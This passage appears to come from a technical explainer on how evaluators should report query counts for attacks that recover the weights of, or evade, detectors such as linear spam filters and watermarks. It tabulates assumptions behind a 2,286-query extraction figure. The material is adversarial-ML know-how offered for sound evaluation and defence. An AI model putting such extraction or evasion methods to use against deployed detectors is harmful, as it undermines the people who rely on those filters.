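Cryptographers have a standard measure because they agreed on assumptions that suit almost every login key. A similar agreement might be possible for a narrow class of detectors, such as linear spam filters that return labels and accept only valid emails. Agreement would be harder for detectors in general, because they differ in the ways that most affect the number of queries needed.

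### What to state beside a query count

Until such an agreement exists, a query count is useful only if the evaluator reports the assumptions behind it. The following table lists these assumptions and states each one for the count of 2,286.

| Item | Entry for the count of 2,286 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Recover the direction of the weights |
| Tolerance, and the inputs used to judge it | Within 0.01, or about 0.3% disagreement on inputs spread evenly over all directions |
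| Type of detector | Linear, with 128 features and a threshold of zero |
| Adversary's prior knowledge | The type of detector and its features, but no labelled examples |
| Answers | Labels without errors |
| Permitted inputs | Any list of 128 real numbers |
| Chance of success | Certain, whatever the weights |
| Basis of the count | Guaranteed maximum for the method of Chen and colleagues, against a proven minimum of 844 for any method |
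| Computation | Negligible |
| Rounds, if answers are slow | 126 |

For evasion, the evaluator should replace the tolerance with the largest change the adversary would accept and say how to measure it. For a watermark, the number of marked pictures the adversary already has belongs under prior knowledge. If the count comes from an experiment, the basis entry should include the attack's name and date, and whether the figure is an average, a median or a maximum.

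A successful attack with 2,286 queries proves that 2,286 are enough, but a different attack might need fewer. To claim that a detector withstands a given number of queries, its owner needs a proven minimum for the same goal and assumptions.
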